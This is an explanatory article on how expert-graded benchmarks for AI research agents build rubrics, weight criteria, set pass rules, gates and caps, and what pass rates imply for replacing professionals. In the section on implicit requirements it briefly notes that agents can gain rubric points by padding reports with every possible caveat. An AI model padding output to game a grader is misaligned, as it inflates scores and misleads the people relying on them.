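# Expert-graded benchmarks for AI research agents: pass rates, partial credit and what they say about replacing professionals

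## What expert-graded benchmarks are and why they exist

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers test and compare AI systems. In an expert-graded benchmark, the tasks resemble professional work, such as a market analysis, an interpretation of experimental data or a tax memo, and people who know the work set the standard for a good result. They may write down beforehand what the work has to contain, or they may judge the finished work. Universities, AI companies and firms that sell evaluation data have published a large number of these benchmarks since 2025. Many test research agents, which are AI systems that search, read, calculate or run experiments over several steps to produce a piece of research.

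### Research agents and the missing answer key

A research agent is essentially a language model running in a loop. The model writes an instruction, such as a search query or a few lines of Python, and the surrounding software executes it and returns the output. The model reads that output and writes the next instruction, repeating until it stops and submits something. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) describes an early commercial example. A user types a request, and over 5 to 30 minutes the agent works through web pages and uploaded files, backtracks when it needs to, plots graphs and returns a report that cites specific passages in its sources. The deliverable is the finished product a task calls for, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a paper.

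An answer key works when a question has one short answer. If the question is which material has a certain band gap and defect density, the grader only has to compare two names. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang et al., 2025) contrasts such questions with the requests people bring to research agents, such as what to consider when changing to a career with strong future growth. That request has many good answers, which run to pages and rest on facts that change from month to month.

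Even when a task has a right answer, matching it may not be enough. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work, gives the example of Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 is better for tax. An agent correctly found that either date preserves a tax break that excludes up to $250,000 of gains. But the agent left out that Anna's eligibility ends around the end of August 2027, because the break requires the owner to have lived in the home for two of the five years before the sale. Graded against an answer key of "either date", this answer would get full marks, but a careful tax adviser would mark it down because a delayed sale could cost Anna the whole exclusion.

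Grading against an answer key can also give too little credit. An analyst who gathers the right evidence but gets the final multiplication wrong receives no credit, even though a colleague could fix the mistake in a minute.

### Rubrics, scores and passes

The usual remedy is a rubric, a list of criteria for grading the deliverable. Each criterion is one requirement that the grader judges separately, and it usually carries points. In an invented example, a hospital's purchasing office wants a memo that compares two blood-glucose meters and recommends one. An expert writes five criteria worth ten points, and an agent's memo scores as follows.

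| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Works out the five-year cost of both meters to within 2% | 3 | No |
| Reports each meter's measured accuracy and cites the test | 2 | Yes |
| Points out that the licence for one meter lapses next year | 3 | Yes |
| Recommends one meter for reasons that follow from the evidence | 1 | Yes |
| Keeps to two pages | 1 | No |

The memo earns 6 of 10 points, so its partial-credit score is 60%. In general, the score for a task is s = Σwᵢxᵢ / Σwᵢ, where wᵢ is the number of points criterion i carries and xᵢ is 1 if the deliverable meets that criterion and 0 if it does not. The agent's benchmark score is normally the average of s over all tasks.

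A pass rule turns the same grades into a pass or a fail. If a deliverable needs 70% of the points to pass, this memo fails. The pass rate is the share of tasks, or of attempts at them, that meet the rule. An agent that scores 60% on each of twenty tasks has an average of 60% and a pass rate of zero. An agent that scores 100% on ten of them and 20% on the other ten has the same average but a pass rate of 50%. Neither number can be calculated from the other. Someone who wants finished work cares about the pass rate, while someone willing to fix a draft may care more about the average score.

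The choice of pass rule matters as much as the grading. If the agent had missed only the lapsing licence, its memo would have earned 7 points and passed, and the hospital might have bought meters that it could not use a year later. Designers can set a stricter rule that requires an answer to meet every criterion. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built AA-Briefcase around multi-week office projects. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the AA-Briefcase criteria than any other model but met all of them on only 3% of tasks. Even under a less strict 70% rule, the pass rate can be well below the average score. *LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, reports that OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind averaged 57.6% of the points on a set of 750 life-science tasks published in June 2026 and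 passed 36.1% of the tasks.

Either kind of percentage also needs a human baseline, the result that professionals get on the same tasks under the same grading. Without one, a reader can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak agent or a rubric that nobody satisfies. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on replicating published machine-learning papers from scratch. On three of the papers, people with or working towards doctorates in the field scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, and OpenAI's o1 model scored 26.6%. The model's score is low against a maximum of 100%, but it is a little under two-thirds of the human score.

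### How experts enter the grading

Most commonly, experts write the rubric and a language model, called a model judge, grades the deliverable on each criterion. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) lists the grading methods of seven earlier benchmarks, six of which rely mainly on a model judge. This is largely because expert grading is expensive. Starace and colleagues found that a human expert needed tens of hours to grade attempts at a single paper, while their model judge did it for about $66.

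Under this arrangement, the experts' knowledge affects the grade only through the wording of the criteria, so that wording matters a great deal. *ResearcherBench* (2025), a set of frontier research questions, has human specialists help write its criteria on the grounds that language models cannot reliably write them alone. For open-ended requests such as recommendations, the criteria in *LifeSearch* (2026) cover how deeply the answer compares the options and whether it respects the user's constraints, which allows for more than one good answer. Benchmarks also differ in whom they call an "expert". Sharma and colleagues use the word for people with a strong scientific or technical background who are skilled at designing and evaluating tasks, but who need not specialize in the subject of each prompt. The consulting benchmark uses former employees of the large strategy and accounting firms.

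Experts can also read the deliverable themselves and grade it on a scale. Asthana and colleagues had a former consultant grade each deliverable from 0 to 3 on five broad criteria, including data accuracy and sound reasoning, and had a second consultant check the grades. A scale leaves more room than a checklist for professional judgment, but also for disagreement between graders. Written descriptions of what scores mean help graders use a scale consistently. *K-Bench* (2026), which uses requests that real users had sent to a scientific agent, has a scale from 0 to 10, where an 8 means that a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits. Its instructions tell the judge not to bunch grades in the "6–7 comfort zone".

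Some benchmarks use blind comparison instead of points. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts see an agent's work on an office task next to a professional's, without labels, and say which is better. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of past freelance projects, similarly has evaluators decide whether the agent's output is at least as good as the freelancer's. The result is a rate of wins and ties, which depends on the quality of the human work. If the professional's version was mediocre, an agent can match it with work that no client should accept.

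Reviewers can grade a whole research project as they would a paper, by deciding whether it deserves publication. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, where scientists graded agents' work on the scientists' own unpublished questions.

### Tests that a program can score

The alternative to expert grading is a test that code can score, such as ScienceAgentBench. According to the survey *Work Agents* (2026), its grading software runs each program the agent wrote and checks that it executes and that its output meets criteria fixed for the task. Kirgis and colleagues describe automatic checking as objective, repeatable and cheap to scale. However, it only works for tasks where success can be reduced to a measurement chosen in advance.

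*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a large benchmark led from the University of California, Berkeley, illustrates that restriction, because experts supply its tasks and code does most of the scoring. Professionals upload projects that once took them days or weeks, and engineers turn each into a runnable test with reference files that the agent cannot see. The benchmark would reject the task "Design an RPG game with monsters" because nothing in the result can be checked objectively. It would accept reproducing a particular existing game, since software can compare the maps and characters with the original. This requirement admits a great deal of engineering and data work, but it tends to exclude deciding which hypothesis is worth testing or what evidence would settle a question, which are a large part of what people mean by research.

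Many benchmarks mix the two approaches. Of the 70 science and mathematics tasks that Waters, Nuzzi and Looram (2026) collected, 35 have an answer that software can match exactly, 34 go to a panel of five model judges and one uses both methods. Asthana and colleagues combine their consultants' grades with a list of yes-or-no checks on each deliverable, so that a wrong report cannot get a high score just because it is polished.

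### From exam questions to research tasks

Expert-written tests for language models began as exams. GPQA, a multiple-choice science test that PhD-level experts wrote to resist a web search, appeared in November 2023. According to *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 scored 39% on it against an expert baseline of 70%, and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. Humanity's Last Exam, a harder collection of mostly short-answer questions from hundreds of contributors, followed at the start of 2025, and OpenAI's deep research agent scored 26.6% on it that February. By then agents were producing reports and code that no exam could grade, so designers turned to rubrics. PaperBench came out in April 2025 with 8,316 separately gradable requirements for 20 papers, followed by ResearcherBench in July and ResearchRubrics in November. The best commercial agents at the time met just under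 68% of the ResearchRubrics criteria on average. In January 2026 *FrontierScience* used both formats. GPT-5.2 got 77% of the short-answer olympiad problems right and passed 25% of the research problems, where a pass took 7 of 10 rubric points. The gap reflects more than the difference in format, since each research problem was meant to take a scientist at least three to five hours, and the designers had discarded or reworked problems on which OpenAI's own models did well. Later in 2026, benchmark tasks became more like ordinary professional work, with files to sort through and problems that the client had not thought to raise.

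### What the scores are supposed to settle

Most readers of these scores want to know what they imply for the scientists, analysts and consultants who do such work now, and the published figures can be used to support very different answers. Patwardhan and colleagues concluded in October 2025 that the best models were "approaching industry experts in deliverable quality". In July 2026 the payments news site PYMNTS covered Agents' Last Exam under the headline *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* and remarked that "AI agents were supposed to be taking over jobs by now". Both statements rest on real measurements, but the tasks and grading were different. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham compared three benchmarks of professional work in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and found top scores of 74%, 30% and 4%.

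Claims that agents can substitute for professionals are often confused with claims that agents can assist them. Substitution means that an agent does the work and no professional does it or checks it. An employer considering substitution needs to know how often the work can be used unchanged and how much damage the rest would do. Assistance means that an agent does part of the work while a professional directs, checks or repairs it. The 60% memo about glucose meters is useless as a substitute for a professional's work. As a draft, it might save the purchasing office an afternoon, or waste one if finding the wrong figure takes as long as working out the costs afresh. Neither score measures how much time the draft would save or waste.

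Benchmark tasks also differ from jobs. Brand and Burnham point out that the tasks in all three of their benchmarks are well defined and isolated from the rest of a business, with no client to question or colleague to consult. They therefore expect progress on them to yield better assistants for isolated tasks rather than drop-in replacements for entire jobs. How much anyone can conclude about a profession from an agent's scores and pass rates on such tasks depends on who wrote the criteria, what counts as a pass, how closely graders agree and how professionals score on the same work.

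## How experts write the tasks and the rubrics

OpenAI published LifeSciBench in June 2026 with Tacit Labs, the company that coordinated the outside scientists who worked on it. Liu and colleagues describe most stages of its construction and print several of its rubrics, so readers can see where the experts' decisions affect the scores.

### From a survey to 19,020 criteria

The designers asked working scientists which kinds of work they did most often in applied research. They grouped the replies into seven categories, including evidence handling, experimental design and scientific communication, and planned the tasks around them. Every task counts equally in the overall score, regardless of how much time scientists spend on that kind of work.

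The designers then recruited 173 scientists to write the tasks. Each had a PhD in a relevant field and at least two years' experience in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. Each task includes a rubric, any files the agent needs, and a question worded as a scientist might put it to a knowledgeable colleague. Just over half of the 750 tasks come with files, such as gel images or raw sequencing data. The agent gives one answer and cannot ask the scientist to clarify the question.

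The rubrics contain 19,020 criteria, about 25 per task. Each criterion must cover a single claim, calculation or decision, and a grader must be able to mark it as met or unmet from the answer alone. Writers must support each criterion with the task's material, accepted facts or expert consensus, and may not count the same requirement twice.

These rules give the writer a lot of freedom in assigning points. In one task, the agent reviews a study of DNA methylation in liver disease that used several unsuitable methods. The rubric has 11 criteria worth 68 points. Ten points go to recommending the quality-control method pOOBAH, and 12 go to saying that the researchers must check a certain column of a reference file before handling duplicate measurements. An answer that meets only the other nine criteria gets 46 points, or 67.6%, and fails under the benchmark's 70% pass rule. If another specialist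 had given the two missed criteria 30% of the points or less, instead of 32.4%, the same answer would have passed.

Writers could revise a task as many times as needed. Accepted tasks went through an average of six automated review cycles and at least two rounds of review by experts. The experts checked the facts, the wording and whether the rubric matched the question, and they required each task to involve real scientific judgment. A task also needed either a verifiable correct answer or agreement among at least 90% of domain experts.

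Liu and colleagues do not report how many experts judged each task. With fewer than ten, 90% agreement means that everyone agreed. The rule keeps an agent from losing points over one scientist's personal opinion, but it also favors questions with settled answers, and much research concerns questions on which specialists disagree. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of finance and law, an independent expert marked each criterion in every finished rubric "agree" or "disagree". The experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. That figure measures the quality of the finished rubrics, whereas the 90% rule was a requirement for including a task in LifeSciBench.

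Finally, 453 scientists who had not written any of the tasks rated them. They averaged 12 years of experience in their fields, and 97% had a doctorate or equivalent.

| Statement about the task | Strongly agreed | Agreed overall |
|---|---|---|
| It reflects realistic life-science work | 86.8% | 98.3% |
| It tests the right reasoning and expertise | 86.4% | 98.1% |
| It rests on suitable evidence or expert consensus | 77.1% | 96.5% |
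| It is a strong evaluation task overall | 79.1% | 96.6% |

The ratings are good evidence that the tasks resemble scientists' work. They are weaker evidence about the rubrics, since a scientist can recognize a realistic problem without checking the points assigned to each of 25 criteria. Rating a task is also much easier than doing it, so the ratings do not show how the validators would have scored on the tasks. The writers and validators were different people, but Tacit coordinated both groups.

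### Requirements the prompt leaves out

LifeSciBench's reviewers checked that each rubric rewarded only what its question asked for, but they missed some extra requirements. One prompt asks the agent to analyze a cervical cancer sample and recommend one or two targeted therapies from three named types. A good adviser might well add that checkpoint inhibitors, a different type of cancer drug, may work poorly because the sample has no distinct cluster of immune cells. The rubric awards three points for saying so, although the prompt doesn't ask for it.

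Surge AI made the opposite choice in DAYJOB: Tax, published in October 2026. Its tax experts wrote 50 assignments with a total of 1,789 files, and they gave credit for raising problems the client had missed. In one assignment, the owner of a company that services industrial silos assumes the company operates only in Alabama. Its dispatch log shows crews working in five states, which affects where it may owe tax. Asthana and colleagues similarly planted traps in their consulting tasks.

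In the case of Anna's condo, she asked only which of two sale dates was better for tax, not how long she could wait. OpenAI's Astra never mentioned the August 2027 deadline in five attempts, while Claude Opus mentioned it all five times. LifeSciBench's reviewers would probably have removed a criterion about the deadline because Anna did not ask for one. Without that criterion, the two agents could have received the same score.

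*LifeSearch*, which Tencent researchers published in October 2026, labels each requirement as explicit if the user stated it or implicit if the task reasonably implies it. In one task, someone choosing between two American universities asks for tuition fees and the middle range of admitted students' SAT scores, with its midpoint, preferably from official sources. Using official data first is an explicit requirement. The implicit requirements include explaining how the midpoint was calculated, which the writers marked as essential, and putting each university on its own row of a table, which they marked as nice to have.

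The labels would allow separate scores for the two kinds, but the *LifeSearch* score adds them together, so it does not show whether an agent ignored instructions or failed to anticipate what the user needed. Sharma and colleagues use a similar distinction in ResearchRubrics, where an answer that explains a medical treatment might also need to mention side effects. They attribute the agents' lost points mainly to missed implicit context and poor reasoning about the information the agents found.

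Explicit requirements in a rubric measure whether an agent can carry out a well-specified assignment, and implicit ones also measure whether it notices what a good professional would raise unprompted. A small experiment by Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, helps to distinguish failing to notice something from not knowing it. They built 20 tasks from real laboratory records and graded agents largely on whether they chose the same next step as the laboratory. They then took five central decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence to each prompt pointing GPT-6 Astra to evidence it already had, after which it got all five right.

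In one of these tasks, four of the five agents designed the right experiment but ranked it second. With the added sentence, a hint to rank first the experiment that could "tell a cause from a bystander", Astra met 15 of 20 criteria, up from 4. Reilly and colleagues conclude that the agents have the biological knowledge but do not reliably use it. They ran each prompt only once with the hint and once without, so chance may explain part of the improvement. The hint also partly reveals the laboratory's standard for choosing its experiment, which a new employee could have learned by asking a colleague. Some of the original failures may therefore reflect missing instructions more than poor judgment.

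A biologist directing an agent could add such a sentence, but Anna could not, because she did not know there was a deadline. So scores on explicit requirements are better evidence of how well an agent can assist an expert, while scores that include implicit requirements are better evidence of whether it can replace one.

Implicit requirements can bring one expert's preferences into the rubric as if they were professional standards. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) borrows two terms from educational testing for the errors that rubric writers have to balance. "Construct underrepresentation" means leaving out something that matters, which can happen when a rubric strictly bans criteria the task didn't request. "Construct-irrelevant variance" means giving points for something irrelevant. To detect these errors, the method has five expert personas list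 a task's objectives and rate how well each criterion serves each one. It mixes in decoys, such as generic statements about quality and plausible criteria from a neighboring field. If the decoys score as well as the real criteria, the rubric is suspect.

Agents can also gain points on implicit requirements by listing every possible caveat. In *LifeSearch*, agents that wrote longer reports tended to score higher (rank correlation 0.60 across 12 agents), though this may be because longer reports contained more of what the user wanted. To discourage padding, Sharma and colleagues use negative criteria, which subtract points for irrelevant or incorrect content.

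### Choosing tasks that agents fail

A benchmark on which every agent scores 100% cannot show which agent is better, so designers look for difficult tasks. *LifeSearch* started with requests from hired crowd workers and kept those that were sufficiently complex. Experts then broke each request into subtasks and added requirements to test particular skills. After writing the rubrics, the team checked low-scoring tasks for flaws and "tightened" tasks that had proved too easy. Reilly and colleagues likewise rework any task that a test agent passes trivially.

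As a result, the scores do not measure how much ordinary work an agent can do. Suppose an office receives 1,000 research requests a month, of which 800 are routine and 200 are hard. An agent completes 90% of the routine requests and 20% of the hard ones, so it completes 720 + 40 = 760 requests, or 76%. If a benchmark consists of 10 of the routine requests and 90 of the hard ones, the same agent completes 9 + 18 = 27 of them, or 27%.

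If an agent succeeds on 20% of hard tasks and 90% of ordinary ones, its overall success rate is h × 20% + (1 − h) × 90%, where h is the share of hard tasks. Predicting the office result from the benchmark result therefore requires the agent's success rate on each kind of task and the office's own mix of tasks. The best *LifeSearch* score, 63.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, comes without a success rate for ordinary requests, and it is an average partial-credit score rather than a pass rate.

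Two results from October 2026 show how far apart scores in neighboring fields can be. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026), Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts at simplified versions of four tasks from Mercor's accounting benchmark. On DAYJOB: Tax, where an attempt must meet at least 95% of the criteria to pass, the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of the time. The two tests differ in subject, grading and difficulty, but either result alone would give a badly incomplete picture of how well AI handles financial paperwork.

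Selecting tasks that agents fail can also increase the share of faulty ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 draft tasks have a rubric mistake that makes them impossible to pass, and a test agent passes 600 of the other 950. If the designer keeps only the tasks the agent failed, the benchmark contains 350 sound tasks and all 50 faulty ones. The faulty share rises from 5% to 12.5%, which limits any agent's pass rate to 87.5%.

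This is why the *LifeSearch* team's recheck of its low-scoring tasks matters. In LabBench, 182 of the 406 criteria were not met by any agent. The experiment with hints makes it less likely that the criteria are unreasonable, but it covered only five of the decisions.

The choice of test agent can affect the ranking too. If designers use one company's model to weed out easy tasks, they remove tasks that this model does well, but a rival may still find some of the remaining tasks easy. *FrontierScience* filtered its problems with OpenAI's own models, so it may understate how well those models perform relative to others.

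Some benchmark designers see no reason to represent ordinary work. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that anyone tracking the progress of the best models should test the fields where those models will matter most. They include chip design and quantitative trading, leave out government, real estate and insurance, and report a best score of 12%. In the same month, November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks. Routine tasks are closer to ordinary work, but interpreting a score on them would still require knowing how often each task comes up.

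Benchmarks taken together are no more representative. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches 29 benchmarks to the tasks that make up American occupations. The benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, about 5%, and only 208 of 923 occupations have any task with at least five benchmark prompts. The map also concentrates on benchmarks that models have not yet mastered, so it tends to leave out work that AI already does well.

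### Leaks, costs and commercial interests

Language models learn from text on the web, so a published task can end up in their training data. A leaked rubric is particularly damaging because it lists exactly what earns points, and the problem is worst for implicit requirements. Surge AI's article explains Anna's deadline, so a model trained on it could mention August 2027 without inferring from the task that the date mattered. Many research agents can also search the web during the test, so they may find such material even if they weren't trained on it. Liu and colleagues allowed unrestricted browsing.

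Some benchmarks keep tasks secret to reduce the chance that agents have already seen them. Mercor (2026) hides the 160 test tasks of its accounting benchmark, while *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025) keeps 400 cases closed and publishes 100. Reilly and colleagues use laboratory data that an agent is unlikely to have seen online. Surge AI, Sharma and colleagues, and the *LifeSearch* team have published their tasks.

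Publishing a rubric lets outsiders find its mistakes. The unrequested point about checkpoint inhibitors is visible only because Liu and colleagues printed that rubric. They warn that licensing, privacy and biological safety may limit the release of the rest. An OpenAI research lead said the company would put portions of LifeSciBench on independent leaderboards (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks*).

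Replacing a leaked benchmark takes a lot of human labor. Sharma and colleagues spent more than 2,800 hours on 101 prompts, or about 28 hours per prompt. *LifeSearch* took more than 4,500 hours for 203 tasks, or about 22 hours each. In both cases that is a little over an hour per criterion. Liu and colleagues do not say how long LifeSciBench took, but at these rates its 750 tasks would have needed roughly 17,000 to 21,000 hours, about a decade of full-time work for one person.

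The expense helps explain why some benchmarks are so small. LabBench has only 20 tasks, so the 95% confidence interval for GPT-6 Astra's score of 40.8% runs from 34% to 48%. Expense also affects who writes the tasks and rubrics. The *LifeSearch* annotators were full-time employees with annotation experience, and the team mentions bringing in specialists to help with the rubrics only for finance.

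The organizations that can afford this work often have a commercial interest in the results. Surge AI and Mercor sell expert-written data, and a low score on difficult professional tasks suggests that AI companies need more of that data. Gamow Labs, which built LabBench, ends its announcement by offering to produce such tasks at scale. This interest does not make the scores wrong, and data sellers sometimes publish higher ones, such as Barton's accounting result, which came from Mercor.

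OpenAI has a different interest because it is ranking its own models. It explains in *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* that it designed LifeSciBench to measure and improve that model. GPT-Rosalind then came first of the five models tested, three of which were OpenAI's and none Anthropic's. According to Buntz's interview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 graded the answers. Outside scientists wrote the rubrics, which limits OpenAI's influence on individual criteria but does not remove the advantage of developing a model with a particular benchmark in mind. Liu and colleagues themselves tell readers to consider OpenAI's role.

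Tencent's Hy4 Preview came third of 12 on the company's own benchmark, *LifeSearch*, and its older Hy3 came tenth. A Google model did the grading. Tencent also asked people to rank the reports of seven systems on 30 tasks. They ranked Hy3 last, whereas it came fifth under the rubrics. The rubric ranking is more favorable to Tencent, but with so few tasks the difference could easily be chance.

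## How criteria become a score or a pass

Once a grader has marked every criterion, the benchmark's designers still have to decide how to combine the marks and how many points are enough to pass. Depending on the scoring rules, the same judgment of a memo can produce different scores. The glucose-meter memo earned 6 of 10 points, or 60%. If the rubric also took off two points for a price without a source, and the memo contained one, it would score 40%. If the designers gave no credit to a memo with the wrong five-year cost, it would score zero.

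### Adding up the points

The formula behind the 60%, s = Σwᵢxᵢ / Σwᵢ, treats each criterion as either met or unmet. Many rubrics also allow values of xᵢ between 0 and 1. One FrontierScience problem by Wang and colleagues concerns phthalocyanines, a family of dyes. An answer earns a full point for explaining why the traditional synthesis gives chemists little control over certain positions in the molecule, and half a point for mentioning the method's limits in general terms. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a model judge to rate each criterion from 0 to 4, rescales the ratings to between 0 and 1, and takes their weighted average.

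*DEEPRUBRIC* and *Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) both use this average as a reward for training research agents. An agent gets the same reward for meeting three easy one-point criteria as for meeting one hard three-point criterion, so badly chosen weights can affect what agents learn as well as how they rank.

Rubrics in the science benchmark by Waters and colleagues have between 1 and 40 criteria, so the designers rescale the weights so that each task's total is 100. Otherwise a task with a long rubric could count for more than one with a short rubric. PaperBench nests its criteria inside broader ones and takes a weighted average at each level.

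Some rubrics subtract points for faults. In *PRBench*, an answer can lose points for discussing a section of the US tax code that has nothing to do with the question. With deductions, the formula becomes

s = Σwᵢxᵢ / W⁺, limited to the range from 0 to 1,

where wᵢ is negative for a fault, xᵢ is 1 if the deliverable has that fault, and W⁺ is the sum of the positive weights alone. A deliverable with every merit and no faults therefore scores exactly 100%. *DeliverBench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage professional projects, normalizes its scores in this way and gives both credits and deductions whole-number weights of up to 10.

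The lower limit keeps one terrible answer from dragging down an agent's average, but it also hides how bad that answer was. A memo that earns two points and loses five gets zero, the same as a blank page. These are very different failures for an employer considering replacing professionals with an agent, because only the memo could lead someone to buy the wrong meters.

Ratings on a scale need one more step. In the consulting benchmark, Asthana and colleagues average the five expert ratings, each from 0 to 3, and combine that average r̄ with V, the percentage of yes-or-no checks that the report met:

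score = 0.5 × V + 0.5 × (r̄ / 3) × 100.

Checks and ratings each contribute up to 50 points, so a report that meets 60% of its checks and has an average rating of 2 scores 30 + 33.3 = 63.3. Asthana and colleagues call this equal split a default, and other splits changed the agents' average scores by less than 1.5 points.

Averaging ratings assumes that every step on the scale is equal, which is doubtful when the designers have given the numbers specific meanings. *K-Bench* defines scores of 0, 3, 5, 8 and 10 and has the judge interpolate between them. An agent that gets a 10 on one task and a 6 on another averages 8, the grade for work that a scientist would accept with minor edits, even though its work on the second task falls below that standard.

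### Gates and caps

A weighted average lets an agent make up for any failure with points earned elsewhere. One LifeSciBench task asks whether a study of mice carrying human immune cells is enough proof to support a new antibody for Alzheimer's disease. Liu and colleagues print all 11 criteria, worth 72 points in total. Nearly all the points are for describing the limitations of the mouse model, and only five are for concluding that the study is not sufficient proof. An answer that listed every limitation but concluded that the proof was sufficient would earn 67 points, or 93%, and pass. The scoring does not require the right conclusion, although an agent that understood the limitations so well would probably reach it.

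*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* calls this problem "compensating credit" and suggests a simple test. The designer imagines a response that fails one essential requirement but meets every other criterion, then calculates how much of the full score it would still earn.

The usual remedy is a gate, a criterion whose failure fails the whole deliverable. Maloo (2026), in *KWBench*, uses gates for 223 workplace problems in which the obvious reading of the situation is wrong. Each task has five mandatory criteria, five that are good to have and five that mark ideal work. The score is

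- 0 if the response fails any mandatory criterion
- 0.40 + 0.35g + 0.25i otherwise, where g and i are the shares of good-to-have and ideal criteria that it meets.

In one task, a manager wants a performance improvement plan for a talented engineer whose behavior has driven three colleagues to quit. The engineer once sued a former employer for wrongful termination and is solely responsible for three critical systems. One mandatory criterion is that the plan must not rely on feedback from colleagues, since the engineer could later argue in court that those colleagues were biased. Maloo argues that a single weakness like this compromises the whole document, so an average over the other criteria would overstate its value. All the leading models wrote a conventional plan and scored zero.

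Claude Opus 4.6 had the best result on KWBench in April 2026. It passed the gate on 27.9% of tasks and averaged 82.6% on those, but only 22.6% overall, because failing the gate gives a score of zero. Models that scored zero on a task still met about half of its other criteria, so their scores would have been much higher without the gate.

Gates suit work that a single mistake ruins, such as drafting a legal document or calculating a drug dose. Other work loses value more gradually. A market report with one wrong estimate is still useful as a draft, and a score of zero badly understates its usefulness.

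A gate also makes the score depend heavily on a few judgments. *TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) tests agents on designing experiments in simulations built from real laboratory records. A run scores zero unless it gets full credit on every core item in the rubric. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average in November 2026, at 45.0 out of 100. When Wan and Zhu had the model judge grade 36 runs three times each, two runs switched between zero and a positive score, both because of a borderline core item. The judge also checks each fully credited core item twice more and withdraws the credit if either check fails. It does not recheck failed items, so the procedure is biased toward giving runs a zero.

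The consulting benchmark also has a gate, which sets the whole score to zero if any of the five criteria is rated 0. This lowered Claude Opus 4.6's average from 50.2 to 38.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 57.2 to 52.6, but OpenAI's o3-deep-research's only from 61.5 to 61.4. The o3 agent had seven reports with at least one zero, and all seven had zeros on every criterion, so the gate had almost nothing to remove. Claude had 29 reports with at least one zero, many of which had earned substantial credit on other criteria.

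A cap is a milder version of a gate. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a software engineering benchmark, uses both. A change that breaks the project's existing tests scores zero, while one that lacks a property the task's author considered essential can score no more than a set maximum, such as 60%. The benchmark keeps partial credit because four of the models tested earned full marks on only 1.0% to 3.8% of runs, and pass-or-fail scoring would have made them look about equally bad. Under a 70% pass rule, a 60% cap has the same effect on the pass rate as a gate but leaves more information in the average score. If the conclusion about the Alzheimer's antibody were essential, the answer that got it wrong would score 60% with the cap or zero with the gate, instead of 93%, and would fail either way.

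### Pass rules

FrontierScience's research track requires 7 points out of 10 to pass, the same threshold as LifeSciBench's 70% rule. The model judge reads the whole rubric and returns a single total, and the published result is the share of attempts, over 30 trials, that scored at least 7. An answer with 6.5 points fails, so one half-point judgment can decide the outcome. Wang and colleagues say the same grades would also allow a different threshold or an average score.

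Other benchmarks set stricter or more complicated rules. AA-Briefcase reports how often an agent meets all the criteria, and DAYJOB: Tax requires it to meet 95% of them. The consulting benchmark accepts a report only if it gets high ratings, has no zeros and passes at least 80% of the checks. In the format that Waters and colleagues use, each task has its own threshold.

A pass mark set as a share of the points can make some criteria mandatory, which the designers may not have intended. With a 70% threshold, an answer can lose at most 30% of the points, so it must meet any criterion worth more than that. The same applies to a group of criteria worth more than 30% in total if they are always met or missed together. An answer that misses only a criterion worth 5% still passes, however important that criterion is.

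### The tissue-analysis rubric

In LifeSciBench's cervical cancer task, for example, the agent must sort spots on the tissue sample into four clusters and name the dominant cell type in each before recommending one or two therapies. It must also report how common the target molecules are inside and outside the tumor, but only for the targets it recommends.

The rubric printed with the task has 18 criteria worth 76 points, and an answer needs 53.2 to pass. Correctly labeling the clusters earns 30 points. Naming five possible targets earns 21, with nine for a molecule called F3 and the figures that describe it, and three each for TROP2, HER2, NECTIN4 and HER3. The remaining 25 points are for the treatment. Choosing NECTIN4 for this patient and naming a drug that attacks it earns 11, doing the same with HER3 earns another 11, and the warning about checkpoint inhibitors earns three.

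Here is how four answers would score. All of them label the clusters correctly, and the three that recommend a treatment include the warning.

| Answer | Clusters | Targets | Treatment | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names every target but recommends no treatment | 30 | 21 | 0 | 51 (67%) | Fail |
| Recommends both drugs but earns nothing for targets | 30 | 0 | 25 | 55 (72%) | Pass |
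| Recommends both drugs and names only their two targets | 30 | 6 | 25 | 61 (80%) | Pass |
| Recommends only the NECTIN4 drug and names only that target | 30 | 3 | 14 | 47 (62%) | Fail |

Failing the answer that doesn't recommend a treatment is reasonable, since the prompt asked for a recommendation, but that answer misses the pass mark by less than three points. The answer that earns no points for targets is rather artificial. An agent that called NECTIN4 a good target for this patient would almost certainly also get the three points for calling it a potential target. The rubric gives eight points for nearly the same statement, despite the rule against counting a requirement twice.

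The last answer is the most troubling because it fails even though the prompt allows a single therapy and an adviser might have good reasons to recommend only the best one. Adding a sentence that named TROP2, HER2 and HER3 as other potential targets would earn it nine more points, enough to pass with 56. The printed rubric also deducts nothing for exceeding the limit of two therapies, so an agent that recommended a drug for every target would lose no points.

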